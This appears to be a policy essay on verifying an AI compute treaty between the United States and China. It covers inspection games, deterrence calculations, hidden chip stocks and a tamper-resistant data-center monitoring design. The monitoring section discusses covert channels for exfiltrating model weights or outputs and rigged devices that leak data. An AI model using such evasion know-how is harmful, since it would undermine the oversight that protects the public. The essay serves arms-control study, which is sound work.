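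Coe and Vaynman chose these cases for their variety, and the arms races in them account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. But a few selected negotiations cannot show how often the need for secrecy prevented a deal, and some of the outcomes have other explanations. For example, the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to limit missiles in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* puts more weight on a change in the missiles themselves. Early missiles and space rockets used similar launch pads, but by the late 1960s the missiles were in underground silos, which made the two much easier to tell apart.

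### Where AI data centers fit

Vaynman and Volpe's two properties correspond to the two sides of this problem. When a technology's uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need more access, and when the technology is deeply integrated, that access reveals more. Vaynman and Volpe tested this idea on 24 technologies, counting some more than once because their properties had changed over time.

| Uses easy to tell apart? | Deeply integrated? | Cases | Example | Usual result |
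|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 2 | long-range missiles after 1970 | agreements with few obstacles |
| no | no | 6 | nuclear technology | some agreements, often with close inspection |
| yes | yes | 16 | warships | agreements that restrict inspection or do without it |
| no | yes | 5 | cyberweapons | almost no agreements |

Nuclear power plants and weapons programs use similar equipment, but governments have accepted inspectors because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. For other technologies, civilian and military uses are also hard to tell apart, but inspections would reveal much more. The only agreement limiting a technology of this kind is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be in the same category and the obstacles to limiting it to be insurmountable.

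For data centers this is only partly right. Inspectors can easily recognize a large one from outside, but they can't easily tell what its chips are doing. Integration is high, because businesses, researchers, spies and soldiers may all use the same chips. But a compute limit would apply to every large training run, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to decide whether a model was military. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the interwar years, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles instead of trying to pick out military ones. That ban would have been easier to monitor but would have done too much damage to the civilian economy. A ban on the largest training runs would also do some civilian damage, though it would leave most uses of AI alone.

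Vaynman and Volpe's evidence also applies less directly to compute than to weapons. They left out components such as microprocessors, and only five of their cases combine high integration with uses that are hard to tell apart. Their findings are a good reason to expect a compute agreement to be difficult, but they don't show that it is impossible.

### How caution feeds suspicion

Daley argues that fear of spying and fear of cheating can reinforce each other. Suppose Washington asks Beijing for detailed records of power use and network traffic at a declared data center. The records could reveal how often a Chinese laboratory runs experiments, which sites do military work, and how quickly China could redirect its chips in a crisis. Beijing therefore offers only monthly totals. American analysts cannot rule out a forbidden training run with so little detail, and opponents of the agreement cite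 the analysts' doubts to demand hourly records and surprise visits. These would reveal even more, so Beijing becomes more reluctant.

Daley concludes that a better monitor can leave less room for agreement. AI that finds signs of forbidden training in records can also find secrets in them, and a government has to consider what its rival might learn from stored records using future systems.

The cycle is plausible, but governments can break it by asking for less access, as the United States did in the INF talks. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) notes that nuclear verification has ranged from the INF Treaty's intrusive inspections to the test ban's remote sensors, and that the main obstacles to robust verification have been political. Uppsala University (2026) expects oversight of frontier models to remain selective, because deep access to systems and training data is harder to implement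 and justify than reporting rules. Selective oversight would expose fewer secrets but leave more doubt, and a government that feared a decisive loss might find it useless.

Daley's remedy is "filterability," which means designing each check to reveal whether a state is complying and as little else as possible. The inspected state should also be able to see what the inspectors collected and kept. Daley considers this approach unproven for frontier compute against a hostile government.

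### Checking a computation without seeing it

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, gives the most detailed plan for such checks. The plan would add equipment to existing data centers and keep confidential data inside them. The process has three main steps.

1. **Recording.** Devices called network taps copy the traffic between a group of AI chips and the outside world. They turn each piece into a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data but that does not reveal the data. Only the hashes go to the other government. The operator keeps the original traffic, or the means to reproduce it.
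2. **Sampling.** The other government later picks some hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data to a sealed facility inside the data center, and cannot substitute something more innocent because its hash would be different.
3. **Re-running.** Computers in the facility repeat the recorded computation and check that it gives the recorded result. They also check whether the work was permitted. If it was, they report little more than that the sample passed.

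Each government would distrust the other's computers, with good reason. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip in ways nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Under the plan, each side therefore brings its own computers, another party supplies a third set, and a verdict is released only if all three sets give the same result. Glass splitters in the optical cables let the operator see exactly what the other government receives. The two governments need to jointly inspect only simple parts like these splitters, which contain no electronics.

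Random sampling keeps the inspectors' work manageable. By the formula used earlier for whistleblowers, 300 random checks give a 95% chance of catching an operator who misuses 1% of the computations, however large the data center is. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 1% of the capacity could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the strictest proposed limit, in about a month. To have the same chance of catching misuse of 0.1%, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks.

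The system is harder to use for training than for inference. During inference, users' questions and the model's answers cross the tapped links, but during training the chips mostly exchange data with each other. Inspectors would have to put a single boundary around the whole training cluster or tap its internal links, which carry far more data.

Even if a forbidden run escaped notice, the operator would have trouble getting the model out of the building. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to limit secret transmissions, for example by radio or through power lines, to less than a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to transmit. But the same channel could carry about 20 words per second, so a state might leave the model in place and smuggle out its answers.

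Some need for secrecy remains. Computers in the sealed facility would handle model weights and customer data, so even a few leaked bits could matter. A rigged device could leak one bit with each deliberate fault, and the parties would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate and how to decide whether a mismatch came from cheating or a technical error.

### What exists so far

Many of the parts existed by mid-2026, but nobody had demonstrated the complete system.

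| Part | State in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Network taps | in commercial use, for example at stock exchanges, but not designed to withstand a hostile government |
| Device that removes hidden messages from traffic | prototype built from a reprogrammed network switch |
| Exact re-running of AI computations | proof of concept on a model with four billion weights |
| AI inspector that tells training from inference | demonstration using data such as power and memory use |
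| Tests of what a chip's memory contains | early experiments |
| Sealed facility with computers from each side | design, with simpler precedents in nuclear arms control |

In April 2026, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues published a design for a gateway that would record all traffic entering and leaving a data center (*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). They expected a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. That is cheap compared with a data center, but after a demonstration, skilled attackers would still have to try to defeat the system, and both governments would have to trust the results.

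A zero-knowledge proof could eventually replace the sealed facility. It proves mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the computation's private inputs. Researchers have proved a single pass of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) through a model with 13 billion weights. The proof took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip, which could do the original computation in less than a second. Cankaya thinks such proofs may already be useful for some purposes, since inspectors would check only samples. The proofs do not yet reproduce the exact rounding errors of AI chips, so they cannot confirm a result down to the last digit.

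### Sites that nobody declared

These tools apply only to data centers that inspectors know about. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly exclude undeclared compute from the scope of their design. Even if the tools worked perfectly, a determined cheater would use a hidden building, and the earlier estimates suggest that a state might be able to hide 10,000 chips or more.

Good monitoring of declared sites would still help the search a little. If inspectors could confirm with little effort that the declared chips were in place and doing permitted work, intelligence agencies could concentrate on chips missing from the records. But eventually they would want to look inside a suspicious building, because a hash can't show whether a building contains chips.

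The conflict between transparency and security is likely to be most severe at military bases and intelligence compounds. A government could hide chips there, but even an honest government would have good reasons to refuse inspectors. Coe and Vaynman point to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Iran could reasonably fear that visits to those bases would help the United States choose targets.

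Inspectors might accept a meter on a base's power supply instead of a visit. The base's operators might struggle to explain the ten megawatts that 10,000 hidden H100s would draw, but they could plausibly attribute the power for 1,000 to the base's ordinary work.

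## Can an imperfect chance of detection deter cheating?

Satellites, informants and power meters would together still miss some hidden chips. But a government considering hiding chips cannot be sure of escaping detection, and it may lose a lot if caught. In the condition for signing, the chance that a rival will cheat (q) was fixed. Supporters of an agreement hope to lower q through deterrence, by convincing governments that a violation is not worth the risk.

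### The cheater's calculation

Let B be a state's gain from cheating that nobody detects, and P its loss if monitors catch it, both compared with complying. If d is the chance that they catch it, the state expects to gain (1 − d)B and to lose dP. Cheating is a losing bet when the expected loss is larger, which happens when

d > B / (B + P).

| Loss if caught (P) | Value that d must exceed |
|---|---|
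| a ninth of B | 0.9 |
| equal to B | 0.5 |
| 4B | 0.2 |
| 9B | 0.1 |
| 99B | 0.01 |

Monitors who catch only one violation in four could therefore deter a state that, if caught, would lose four times what it hoped to gain. Deterrence also makes it easier for the other side to sign. In the earlier example, a government whose loss from undetected cheating was ten times its gain from mutual restraint (L = 10G) needed a detection probability above 0.9 if it thought its rival had an even chance of cheating. If it believed that the penalty had cut that chance to below 12%, it could sign with monitors who caught one violation in four. A government that feared a decisive loss (L = 100G) would need to believe the chance was below about 1.3%, so it would have to be almost certain that deterrence worked.

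The chance of having detected a hidden site grows over time. If monitors have a 30% chance of finding a site each year, and the years are independent, their chance of finding it within five years is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. But a disguise that fools satellites one year will probably fool them the next. Suppose half of all hidden sites are well disguised, with a 5% chance of discovery each year, and the other half are badly disguised, with a 55% chance. The average chance in the first year is still 30%, but the chance within five years is only about 60%. Dependence between years can also help monitors, since they may be able to use a clue from one year to decide where to look in the next.

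Short projects are harder to deter. With a 30% annual chance of detection, a three-month project has only about a 9% chance of being detected, so the penalty would have to be almost eleven times the gain.

### Why inspectors check at random

The calculation so far treats d as fixed, but inspectors choose when and where to look, and a cheater tries to guess their choice. Mathematicians study this contest as an inspection game. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the aim as finding an inspection scheme that ideally leads a calculating would-be violator to obey the rules.

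Suppose an inspection costs a government 1 unit, an undetected violation does it 20 units of harm, and a detected violation does it no further harm. If the government always inspected, its rival would never cheat and the inspections would seem a waste of money, but if it stopped inspecting, the rival would cheat. The only stable outcome is for both sides to act unpredictably. With P equal to 4B, the government inspects 20% of the time, which makes its rival indifferent between cheating and complying. The rival cheats 5% of the time, which makes the inspections just worth their cost.

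Some cheating therefore persists, and a heavier penalty does not reduce it. If P rose to 9B, the government would inspect only 10% of the time, and its rival would still cheat 5% of the time, because the rate of cheating depends only on the inspecting government's costs.

In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler found a solution, which von Stengel (2014) develops further in *Recursive Inspection Games*. The inspecting government announces how often it will inspect and commits to it, for example by using a roulette wheel whose odds its rival can check. In the first example, if the government commits to inspecting slightly more than 20% of the time, the rival would lose on average by cheating, so it complies. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership and argue that it is a natural role for inspectors. However, the government has to keep paying for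 inspections that it expects to find nothing.

A fixed number of inspections causes another problem, because the rival can count them and knows when none are left. In a game that Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation published in 1962, an inspector spreads a limited number of visits over a larger number of periods. Suppose there is one visit a year, the rival can cheat in any one quarter, and P equals B. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector's best schedule is to visit with a probability of 20% in each of the first three quarters and 40% in the last. Even this schedule does not deter the rival. If it cheats in the first quarter, it has an 80% chance of gaining B and a 20% chance of losing the same amount, for an expected gain of 0.6B. It can do equally well by waiting for the last quarter and cheating only if the visit has already taken place.

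Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspections, with a public randomizing device, instead of a fixed number. If inspectors had a 55% chance of visiting each quarter, whatever had happened before, a cheater would lose on average. This would take an average of 2.2 visits a year, and the rival would never know that the last visit had passed.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year on each party's territory. A challenge inspection is a visit to a suspected site at another party's request. If inspectors had used all 20 by October, a cheater would face no more of them until January. With so few inspections, choosing sites at random is not enough to find hidden ones. If one of 1,000 suspicious buildings housed a covert project, 20 random visits would have a 2% chance of reaching it, and only a penalty above 49B would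 deter the cheater. If informants narrowed the search to 100 buildings, the chance would rise to 20%, and a penalty above 4B would be enough.

### The covert adversary

Cryptographers have based practical security systems on a similar idea. They traditionally assumed that the other party would either follow the rules while trying to learn secrets or cheat in every way it could. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell introduced an opponent between these extremes, which is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They think this describes many businesses and governments, for which the embarrassment and loss of reputation would be too damaging.

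Aumann and Lindell's method lets two parties compute a joint result without showing each other their private data. One party prepares the computation in encrypted form, so it could secretly prepare a different one. To discourage this, the method requires it to send two copies. The other party opens one at random to check it and uses the one left unopened. If one copy is false, the check has a 50% chance of exposing it. Aumann and Lindell call this guaranteed minimum chance the deterrence factor. With ten copies, all but one of which are opened, it rises to 90%. The simplest version takes about twice as much work as a method that is secure only if both parties follow the rules. Protecting against a party that is willing to be caught takes far more work.

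Developers of AI verification could save effort in the same way. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that ideal monitoring devices built into AI chips would take two to five years to develop, and that less secure ones could be ready within months and might still withstand capable states that would face major consequences if caught.

The comparison with cryptography has limits. Aumann and Lindell require that their method never accuse an honest party, and they can prove the minimum chance of exposure, but nobody can prove a minimum chance of finding a hidden building that may not exist. Their guarantee also allows some cheating to succeed, and a successful cheater may learn everything the other party wanted to hide. A company might accept that risk in one transaction more readily than a government would with a superintelligence.

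### Penalties in the AI proposals

Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomatic pressure, economic sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, states could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the forbidden work. To raise the chance of exposure, the draft also offers whistleblowers and their families asylum, bans retaliation against them, and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting a violation. Scher and colleagues expect the mere possibility of a report to discourage cheating, partly because people working on a secret project may fear superintelligence themselves.

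A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block a visit to its own sites, which weakens the threat of inspection. A refusal would look suspicious, but as with Saddam Hussein's palaces, it would be weak evidence of cheating if honest governments also had secrets to protect.

Some supporters of a halt think detection would be likely anyway. In an online discussion of the plan in AI 2040, one participant considered a stricter alternative in which the leading powers dismantle the industry that makes AI chips. The participant estimated a more than 70% chance that espionage would expose a covert project, and thought the other powers would then very probably bomb it. If the 70% were right, a penalty less than half as large as the gain from cheating would deter it. But the figure is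 a personal judgment not based on a model, and it applies to a world where governments have already shown extraordinary determination.

### A prize worth any penalty

Deterrence may fail if the prize is large enough. A government that expects a secret superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage may see B as far larger than any sanctions. If P is only a hundredth of B, d must exceed 0.99 to deter cheating. Other states may also be unable to punish a government that has already won such an advantage, in which case only earlier detection would deter it. With a smaller prize, late detection could still deter, since the other side could impose sanctions after the project had finished.

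The reply is that a hidden project might never win the prize. Let s be the chance that a project achieves its aim if monitors miss it. The state then expects to gain (1 − d)sB, and cheating is a losing bet when

d > sB / (sB + P).

If B is nine times P and success is certain, d must exceed 0.9 to deter cheating. If the project has only a 10% chance of success, d must exceed only about 0.47. A project with few chips would also advance slowly, which gives monitors more time to find it. By the estimates above, a project with 500,000 chips might need ten years to make the progress that a leading company makes in one year. If monitors had an independent 30% chance of finding it each year, they would have a 97% chance of finding it within those ten years.

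This reply works best when a decisive advantage is still a long way off. If a state stole the weights of a model close to superintelligence, or if the pause began just short of it, a few months of secret work might be enough to gain that advantage. The state would then have the most to gain from cheating and face little risk of detection.

B also depends on how a government views the agreement, since both B and P are measured relative to complying. A state that believes the limit will keep it permanently in second place has more to gain from cheating and less to lose if the deal collapses. An agreement that China considered fair would therefore be easier to enforce against China than one that preserved the American lead.

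### Penalties that nobody carries out

Fred Iklé argued in a 1960 RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, that the risk of detection would deter a violator only if it feared consequences that outweighed its gains. Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, brought the argument to a wider audience in January 1961 with the *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?"

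In the article, Iklé was pessimistic about most of the available penalties, as Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. He thought that hostile world opinion would fade too quickly to do lasting damage to a violator. The injured country might let the matter drop to protect policies it considered more important. It could resume the weapons programs it had given up, but this would only restore the situation that would have existed without a treaty. A violator could then reason "heads you lose, tails we're even." Iklé preferred a response that would leave the violator worse off than before, such as a larger military buildup, but the injured country would have to pay for it and risk a more dangerous arms race.

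If a potential cheater doubts that detection would lead to punishment, the effect is the same as a smaller penalty. Suppose the penalty P is 4B, but the cheater believes there is only a one-in-four chance that anyone will impose it. The expected penalty if caught is then B, and the detection probability needed for deterrence rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

Since 1961 governments have created more ways to respond to violations, including standing commissions and international sanctions. But Roberts found few cases in which these had restored compliance without a change of regime in the violating country. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated for the United States, did credit sanctions with helping to persuade North Korea to make concessions in the 1990s. Roberts took some comfort that the worst violators of the time were isolated states, against which the major powers could act together. An AI agreement,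 however, would have to deter the major powers. Under the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, the most serious disputes go to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto action against themselves.

Iklé's problem would be less severe in an AI agreement between the United States and China. Roberts notes that most members of a global treaty may feel little threat from a distant violator and so have little reason to act. In a deal between two countries, the victim would also be the enforcer, and it could restart its own training runs without a coalition.

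Ending the deal may also be a penalty. Iklé's violator is "even" only compared with having no treaty. If it was benefiting from mutual restraint, it loses that benefit. With Gan's payoffs for a pause, a cheater gains 0.7 if nobody notices and loses 1.5 if the other side responds by racing. A 32% chance of detection is then enough to deter it, without any extra punishment. Sanctions that reduced the cheater's payoff by another 1.3 would lower the required chance to 20%.

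This reasoning holds only if the victim is willing to race. As in Gan's other example, a government that fears a race more than being cheated may prefer to do nothing. It could make its threat more believable by agreeing in advance on penalties that take effect without a new political decision. For instance, the agreement could require a state found with undeclared chips to switch off several times as many declared ones until inspectors had completed a search. The victim would lose little by insisting on this penalty, so the cheater would have less reason to suspect a bluff.

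### Evidence that the accused can dispute

Monitors may find signs of cheating that do not convince anyone else. If they have a 50% chance of noticing a project and a 40% chance of then proving it to those who would impose the penalty, the effective probability of detection is 20%.

Roberts describes how past accusations damaged American credibility. The Reagan administration claimed that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but failed to persuade many friendly governments. The Clinton administration bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan without convincing its critics that the plant had helped make weapons. Governments that would rather avoid a confrontation may also find it convenient to dispute the evidence.

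False alarms weaken deterrence in a different way, because they make compliance less attractive. Let f be the chance that an honest state suffers the penalty by mistake. Complying then has an expected cost of fP, and cheating is the worse choice when

d > (B + fP) / (B + P).

If P is 4B, the required detection probability is 20% if mistakes never happen, 24% if f is 5%, and 60% if f is 50%. If a state expects the same punishment whether or not it cheats, the punishment gives it no reason to comply.

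The risk of detection would deter more cheating if the party that detected it could prove it to others. *Calling out cheaters*, a later cryptography paper, extends the method of Aumann and Lindell so that a party that detects cheating also receives a certificate it can publish. The certificate convinces outsiders without revealing the honest party's data, and a dishonest party cannot forge one to frame an honest one. The paper predicts that fear of public humiliation or legal consequences would make even a small chance of detection enough to deter cheating.

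Something similar is possible at declared data centers, where both governments could see that an operator's data did not match the recorded hashes. A hidden building produces no such records, and an informant's account of it is easy to deny.

For such cases, the draft by Scher and colleagues allows weak evidence to justify further checks. The Executive Council can ask for information or call for a challenge inspection, which the accused state must allow within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another party can watch the site and search the people and vehicles leaving it. A state could erase data in a day, but it would struggle to remove thousands of chips unnoticed. Quick access would therefore settle many disputes about whether a cluster exists, unless the accused state used its veto.

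### Cheaters who misjudge the odds

A cheater acts on its own estimate of d, which may be too low. Suppose P is 4B and the true chance of detection is 40%, but the officials running a secret project tell their leader it is 10%. The leader sees an expected gain of 0.5B and goes ahead. The true expected result is a loss of B, but the rival still faces a 60% chance of an undetected violation.

Such errors are easy to make. The officials who want to build a secret site are often the ones who judge how well it is hidden, and a government cannot know all of its rival's intelligence sources. Past successes also encourage optimism. A planner who studied the Soviet biological weapons program might conclude that thousands of people can keep a secret for 14 years.

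A government that does not know its rival's sources can also become more cautious, as American officials expected Soviet planners to be under SALT II. A cautious leader may assume that the rival has an informant even when it has none.

Governments can also correct an underestimate by showing what they can do. They could announce how often they will inspect, as Maschler proposed, or reveal that they have found a site their rival thought was secret. Either would make the threat of detection more believable. Random checks of declared sites still work when the rival knows the odds of inspection. But revealing the discovery of a hidden site might expose an informant or show the rival how to hide the next one better, so intelligence agencies would have to give up some of their ability to catch cheaters in order to deter them.

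### When the penalty is an attack

Each of these weaknesses strengthens the case for heavier penalties. If the penalty P rose from 4 to 19 times the benefit B, a government would have to think the chance of detection was below 5% before cheating looked worthwhile, so a government that greatly underestimated that chance might still be deterred. Some supporters of a halt would therefore threaten to destroy the data centers of a state that kept building toward superintelligence.

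A threat to attack a rival caught cheating might deter cheating, but it could also start a war over a mistake. Suppose that a rival has a 5% chance of having a hidden project in a given year, and that monitors would detect the project 60% of the time but accuse an honest rival 2% of the time. About 61% of their accusations would be correct. If the threat reduced the chance of cheating to 1%, only 23% of accusations would be correct. The more the threat deters cheating, the more likely it is that an attack would be on an innocent country.

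A government would also have little time to check. A year after signing, the project with 20,000 chips in the earlier example could finish its training run in 48 days. An attack after that would probably come too late to eliminate the model, so military planners would press for a decision before inspectors had established the facts. The accused government, expecting an attack, might strike first or move its computing to buried and scattered sites that are harder to monitor.

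Iklé was writing as the superpowers approached mutual assured destruction, in which each could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Roberts notes that this ruled out military punishment, and considers preemptive strikes an option only where such a balance does not hold. The same balance would limit the United States and China. Each might doubt the other's threat to strike a suspicious building, because a strike would risk nuclear war. But if one misjudged the other's resolve, the result could be worse than the violation.

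Milder penalties can achieve much of the same effect. Suppose that monitors have a 20% chance of proving that a state has cheated, in which case it would lose 4B, and a further 30% chance of finding evidence that is only suspicious. If they ignore the suspicious evidence, the cheater keeps its gain of B and breaks even on average. If the evidence instead leads to an inspection that stops the project, and to temporary sanctions that make the state lose half of B, the cheater loses 0.45B on average. A wrongly suspected honest state would also lose half of B, but the other side could lift the sanctions once inspectors had cleared it.

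## Can an agreement limit the harm from cheating that goes unseen?

Deterrence sometimes fails. In Gan's worked example, a 32% chance of timely detection is just enough to deter cheating, but a state that cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of success. Cutting that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, a burden that would outweigh each country's gain from the agreement.

An agreement can instead try to reduce the harm from undetected cheating, which is L in the condition for signing. If a government thinks it has an even chance of being cheated, cutting L from 10G to 2G lowers the detection probability it needs from 0.9 to 0.5.

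### A margin below the danger

The simplest design sets the limit far below the level at which AI becomes dangerous. A limit this strict is easy to break in secret, but a small breach does little harm, and monitors can keep searching for a hidden project while it is still short of the dangerous level.

How long they have depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose that dangerous AI would take D FLOP to train at signing, that the hidden chips can perform C FLOP in a year, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of a each year. A year-long run on the hidden chips becomes enough after

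t = ln(D / C) / ln a

years. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of a that range from 3 to 60. The table assumes that D is 10^29 FLOP, a hundred times the most permissive of the proposed limits. It also includes the slower 1.5-fold rate used earlier.

| Hidden H100s | 1.5-fold fall each year | Threefold fall | 60-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 16.5 years | 6.1 years | 1.6 years |
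| 100,000 | 10.8 years | 4.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000,000 | 5.1 years | 1.9 years | 0.5 years |

Nobody knows D, and estimates of a vary so much that the same margin might last one year or four. A cheater could also cross the margin sooner by training its best existing model further. A wider margin is safer, but it means giving up more of the benefits of AI.

Barnett thinks governments would probably have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. Inspectors could interview researchers about their work. Few people can advance frontier AI, so a state might struggle to recruit them in secret. But researchers could move to a country that does not cooperate, and states may refuse to open classified programs to inspectors. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, restrictions on people will achieve much less.

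### Staying ahead of a hidden project

Plan A, the treaty in AI Futures Project's AI 2040 scenario, lets declared projects advance under inspection so that they stay well ahead of any hidden project.

The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centers that both sides can audit. Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring technology to take one to two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing their interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the plan, put the initial hardware cost at several billion dollars. Monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center.

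Companies would keep training and selling AI below a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. They would publish their research but keep customers' conversations private. In the scenario, AI development pauses in the mid-2030s at the level of top human experts, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

The declared projects stay ahead mainly because they keep adding chips, which a hidden project can't easily do while inspectors watch the factories. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates that total compute in the scenario grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. A hidden stock that made up 1.5% of the world's chips in 2030 would therefore be 0.015% in 2033 and 0.00015% in 2040. Even if the hidden project's AI were as good as the declared projects' AI, it could run far fewer copies.

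The hidden project could copy published algorithms and keep working after the declared projects pause. Even so, with 1.5% of compute, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, according to the earlier estimate. Astral Codex Ten gives this as one reason to finish the plan within a decade or two. Another is that the treaty might collapse first. The agreements that limited American and Russian long-range missiles lasted for decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

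Gan's model is less encouraging about a long pause. Plan A's pause at expert level is supposed to last five years, but in Gan's main example voluntary cooperation lasts less than 19 months, or almost 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Rivals that are closer in strength have even less time. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Plan A would bring China closer to the United States in both compute and algorithms.

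These results concern a whole national program that secretly advances with a growing supply of chips, so they are weak evidence about a small hidden site. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months, but in the scenario it doubles at most once a year after 2034. Slower growth would give monitors more time. Still, the results suggest that misuse of the declared chips could become a greater danger than the hidden ones.

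### Chips that could fuel a race

Davidson compares the permitted chips to dry tinder, because their owners could switch them to a race for superintelligence if the agreement collapsed. Davidson reports the plan's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. With a hundred times as much compute in 2033, an explosion that would have lasted a year would be 25 times faster and take about two weeks. With ten thousand times as much in 2040, it would be about 600 times faster and take less than a day.

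The prospect of such a fast explosion would also strain the treaty while it was in force, because a government that feared its rival might secretly start one would be tempted to start first. More companies and countries would have enough chips to start one, and they could immediately use algorithms that had been published but banned.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the treaty. If an uncontrolled race would almost certainly be fatal anyway, making it faster adds little danger. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, the extra chips could make one possible.

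Plan A proposes to limit the harm from unseen cheating through "mutually assured compute destruction," in which each country would put nearly all its data centers where the other could destroy them. Davidson describes American data centers in Mongolia whose chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running, and Chinese data centers in Canada whose chips would need such messages from the United States. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal broke down, destroying the data centers built since it began should return the world to roughly where it was before the deal.

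Davidson doubts that governments would carry this out. They might have only days to detect a breach and respond, and the cheater could copy its model elsewhere before losing its data centers. The victim would lose its data centers too. If the United States cheated in 2040 and China responded, China's compute would fall from about half the American total to a tenth of it, because each side would be left with stored chips, in proportion to what it held before the deal. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, and expect the same in return.

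A critic of AI Futures Project's plan adds that radar can show that missiles are in the air, but experts might disagree about whether an AI project had broken the rules. A country that depended less on AI might also destroy both sides' chips simply to gain an economic advantage. One of the plan's authors replied that even a loosely structured agreement would be better than the current race.

### Fewer chips for everyone

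Governments could instead limit or dismantle the chip supply. Davidson leans toward banning new data centers and chip factories at first, and letting AI improve slowly through better algorithms. Larsen, a co-author of Plan A, accepts that limiting compute could address the objection and might be easier to enforce. A stricter version would close existing chip factories and destroy many of the chips already made.

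This would also slow a cheater, because the cheater could not replace broken chips. If a fifth of its chips failed each year, a hidden stock of 100,000 would shrink to about 33,000 in five years. But if better algorithms tripled training efficiency each year, the remaining chips could still achieve about 80 times as much as the full stock could at the start. The stock would become less capable over time only if efficiency grew by less than 25% a year.

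A hidden stock of a given size would also matter more if governments destroyed most other chips. A hundred thousand chips are 0.5% of the roughly 20 million in the world today. They would be about 5% of the total if governments destroyed 90% of the rest, and a third if they destroyed 99%. An honest government would then have few chips to catch up with, and might need years to rebuild its factories.

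Less compute could also make AI harder to check. Davidson thinks large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones that reason in a form people cannot read, and a shortage of chips favors the smaller ones. Better algorithms are likely to leak to hidden projects. Developers could reduce this problem by favoring algorithms that work only at large scale, or software that runs badly on other hardware. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer, but prefers to start with fewer chips because governments can add chips later more easily than destroy them.

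### Keeping the ability to restart

A government can limit its losses by preparing to restart its own projects quickly. In Gan's model, the leader keeps its lead only if it can detect a secret advance and restart before the follower catches up. The table shows how many months this leaves for detection.

| When cheating starts | Time to catch up | Restart takes no time | Restart takes 2 months | Restart takes 6 months |
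|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of pause | 12.0 months | 12.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| After 1 year | 8.6 months | 8.6 | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| After 2 years | 5.7 months | 5.7 | 3.7 | too late |

A slow restart also shortens the agreement. If restarting takes two months, voluntary cooperation in Gan's main example lasts about 11 months instead of 19.

Preparations to restart would also help a government cheat, which raises the security dilemma again. If both sides were ready to restart, each would have less warning of a breach by the other, and a false alarm could restart the race within days.

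Chips would be less threatening if both sides could see that they were switched off. Barnett describes this as a last resort for states that do not trust devices that monitor running chips. They would disconnect the chips and let the rival's inspectors check. The chips could then serve as a reserve that neither government could use without the other noticing. The cost is the income they would have earned from customers.

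Governments can also use the pause to make compliance more attractive. Gan finds that cooperation lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9 if both countries commit to the same safety research and can verify it. The research makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, although it doesn't make cheating any harder.

### Starting with smaller promises

Governments could start with promises that are less risky than a pause and would do them little harm if the other side broke them. One example is the incident warnings that Washington and Beijing have already agreed to exchange. They could then declare large training runs in advance. A state that hid a run would gain some secrecy, but its rival would still be training its own models.

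An agreement could also delay the use of new models for AI research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests letting companies do this research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. A company that secretly broke the rule would be using newer models than its rivals, but the rivals could drop their own delay as soon as they found out. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

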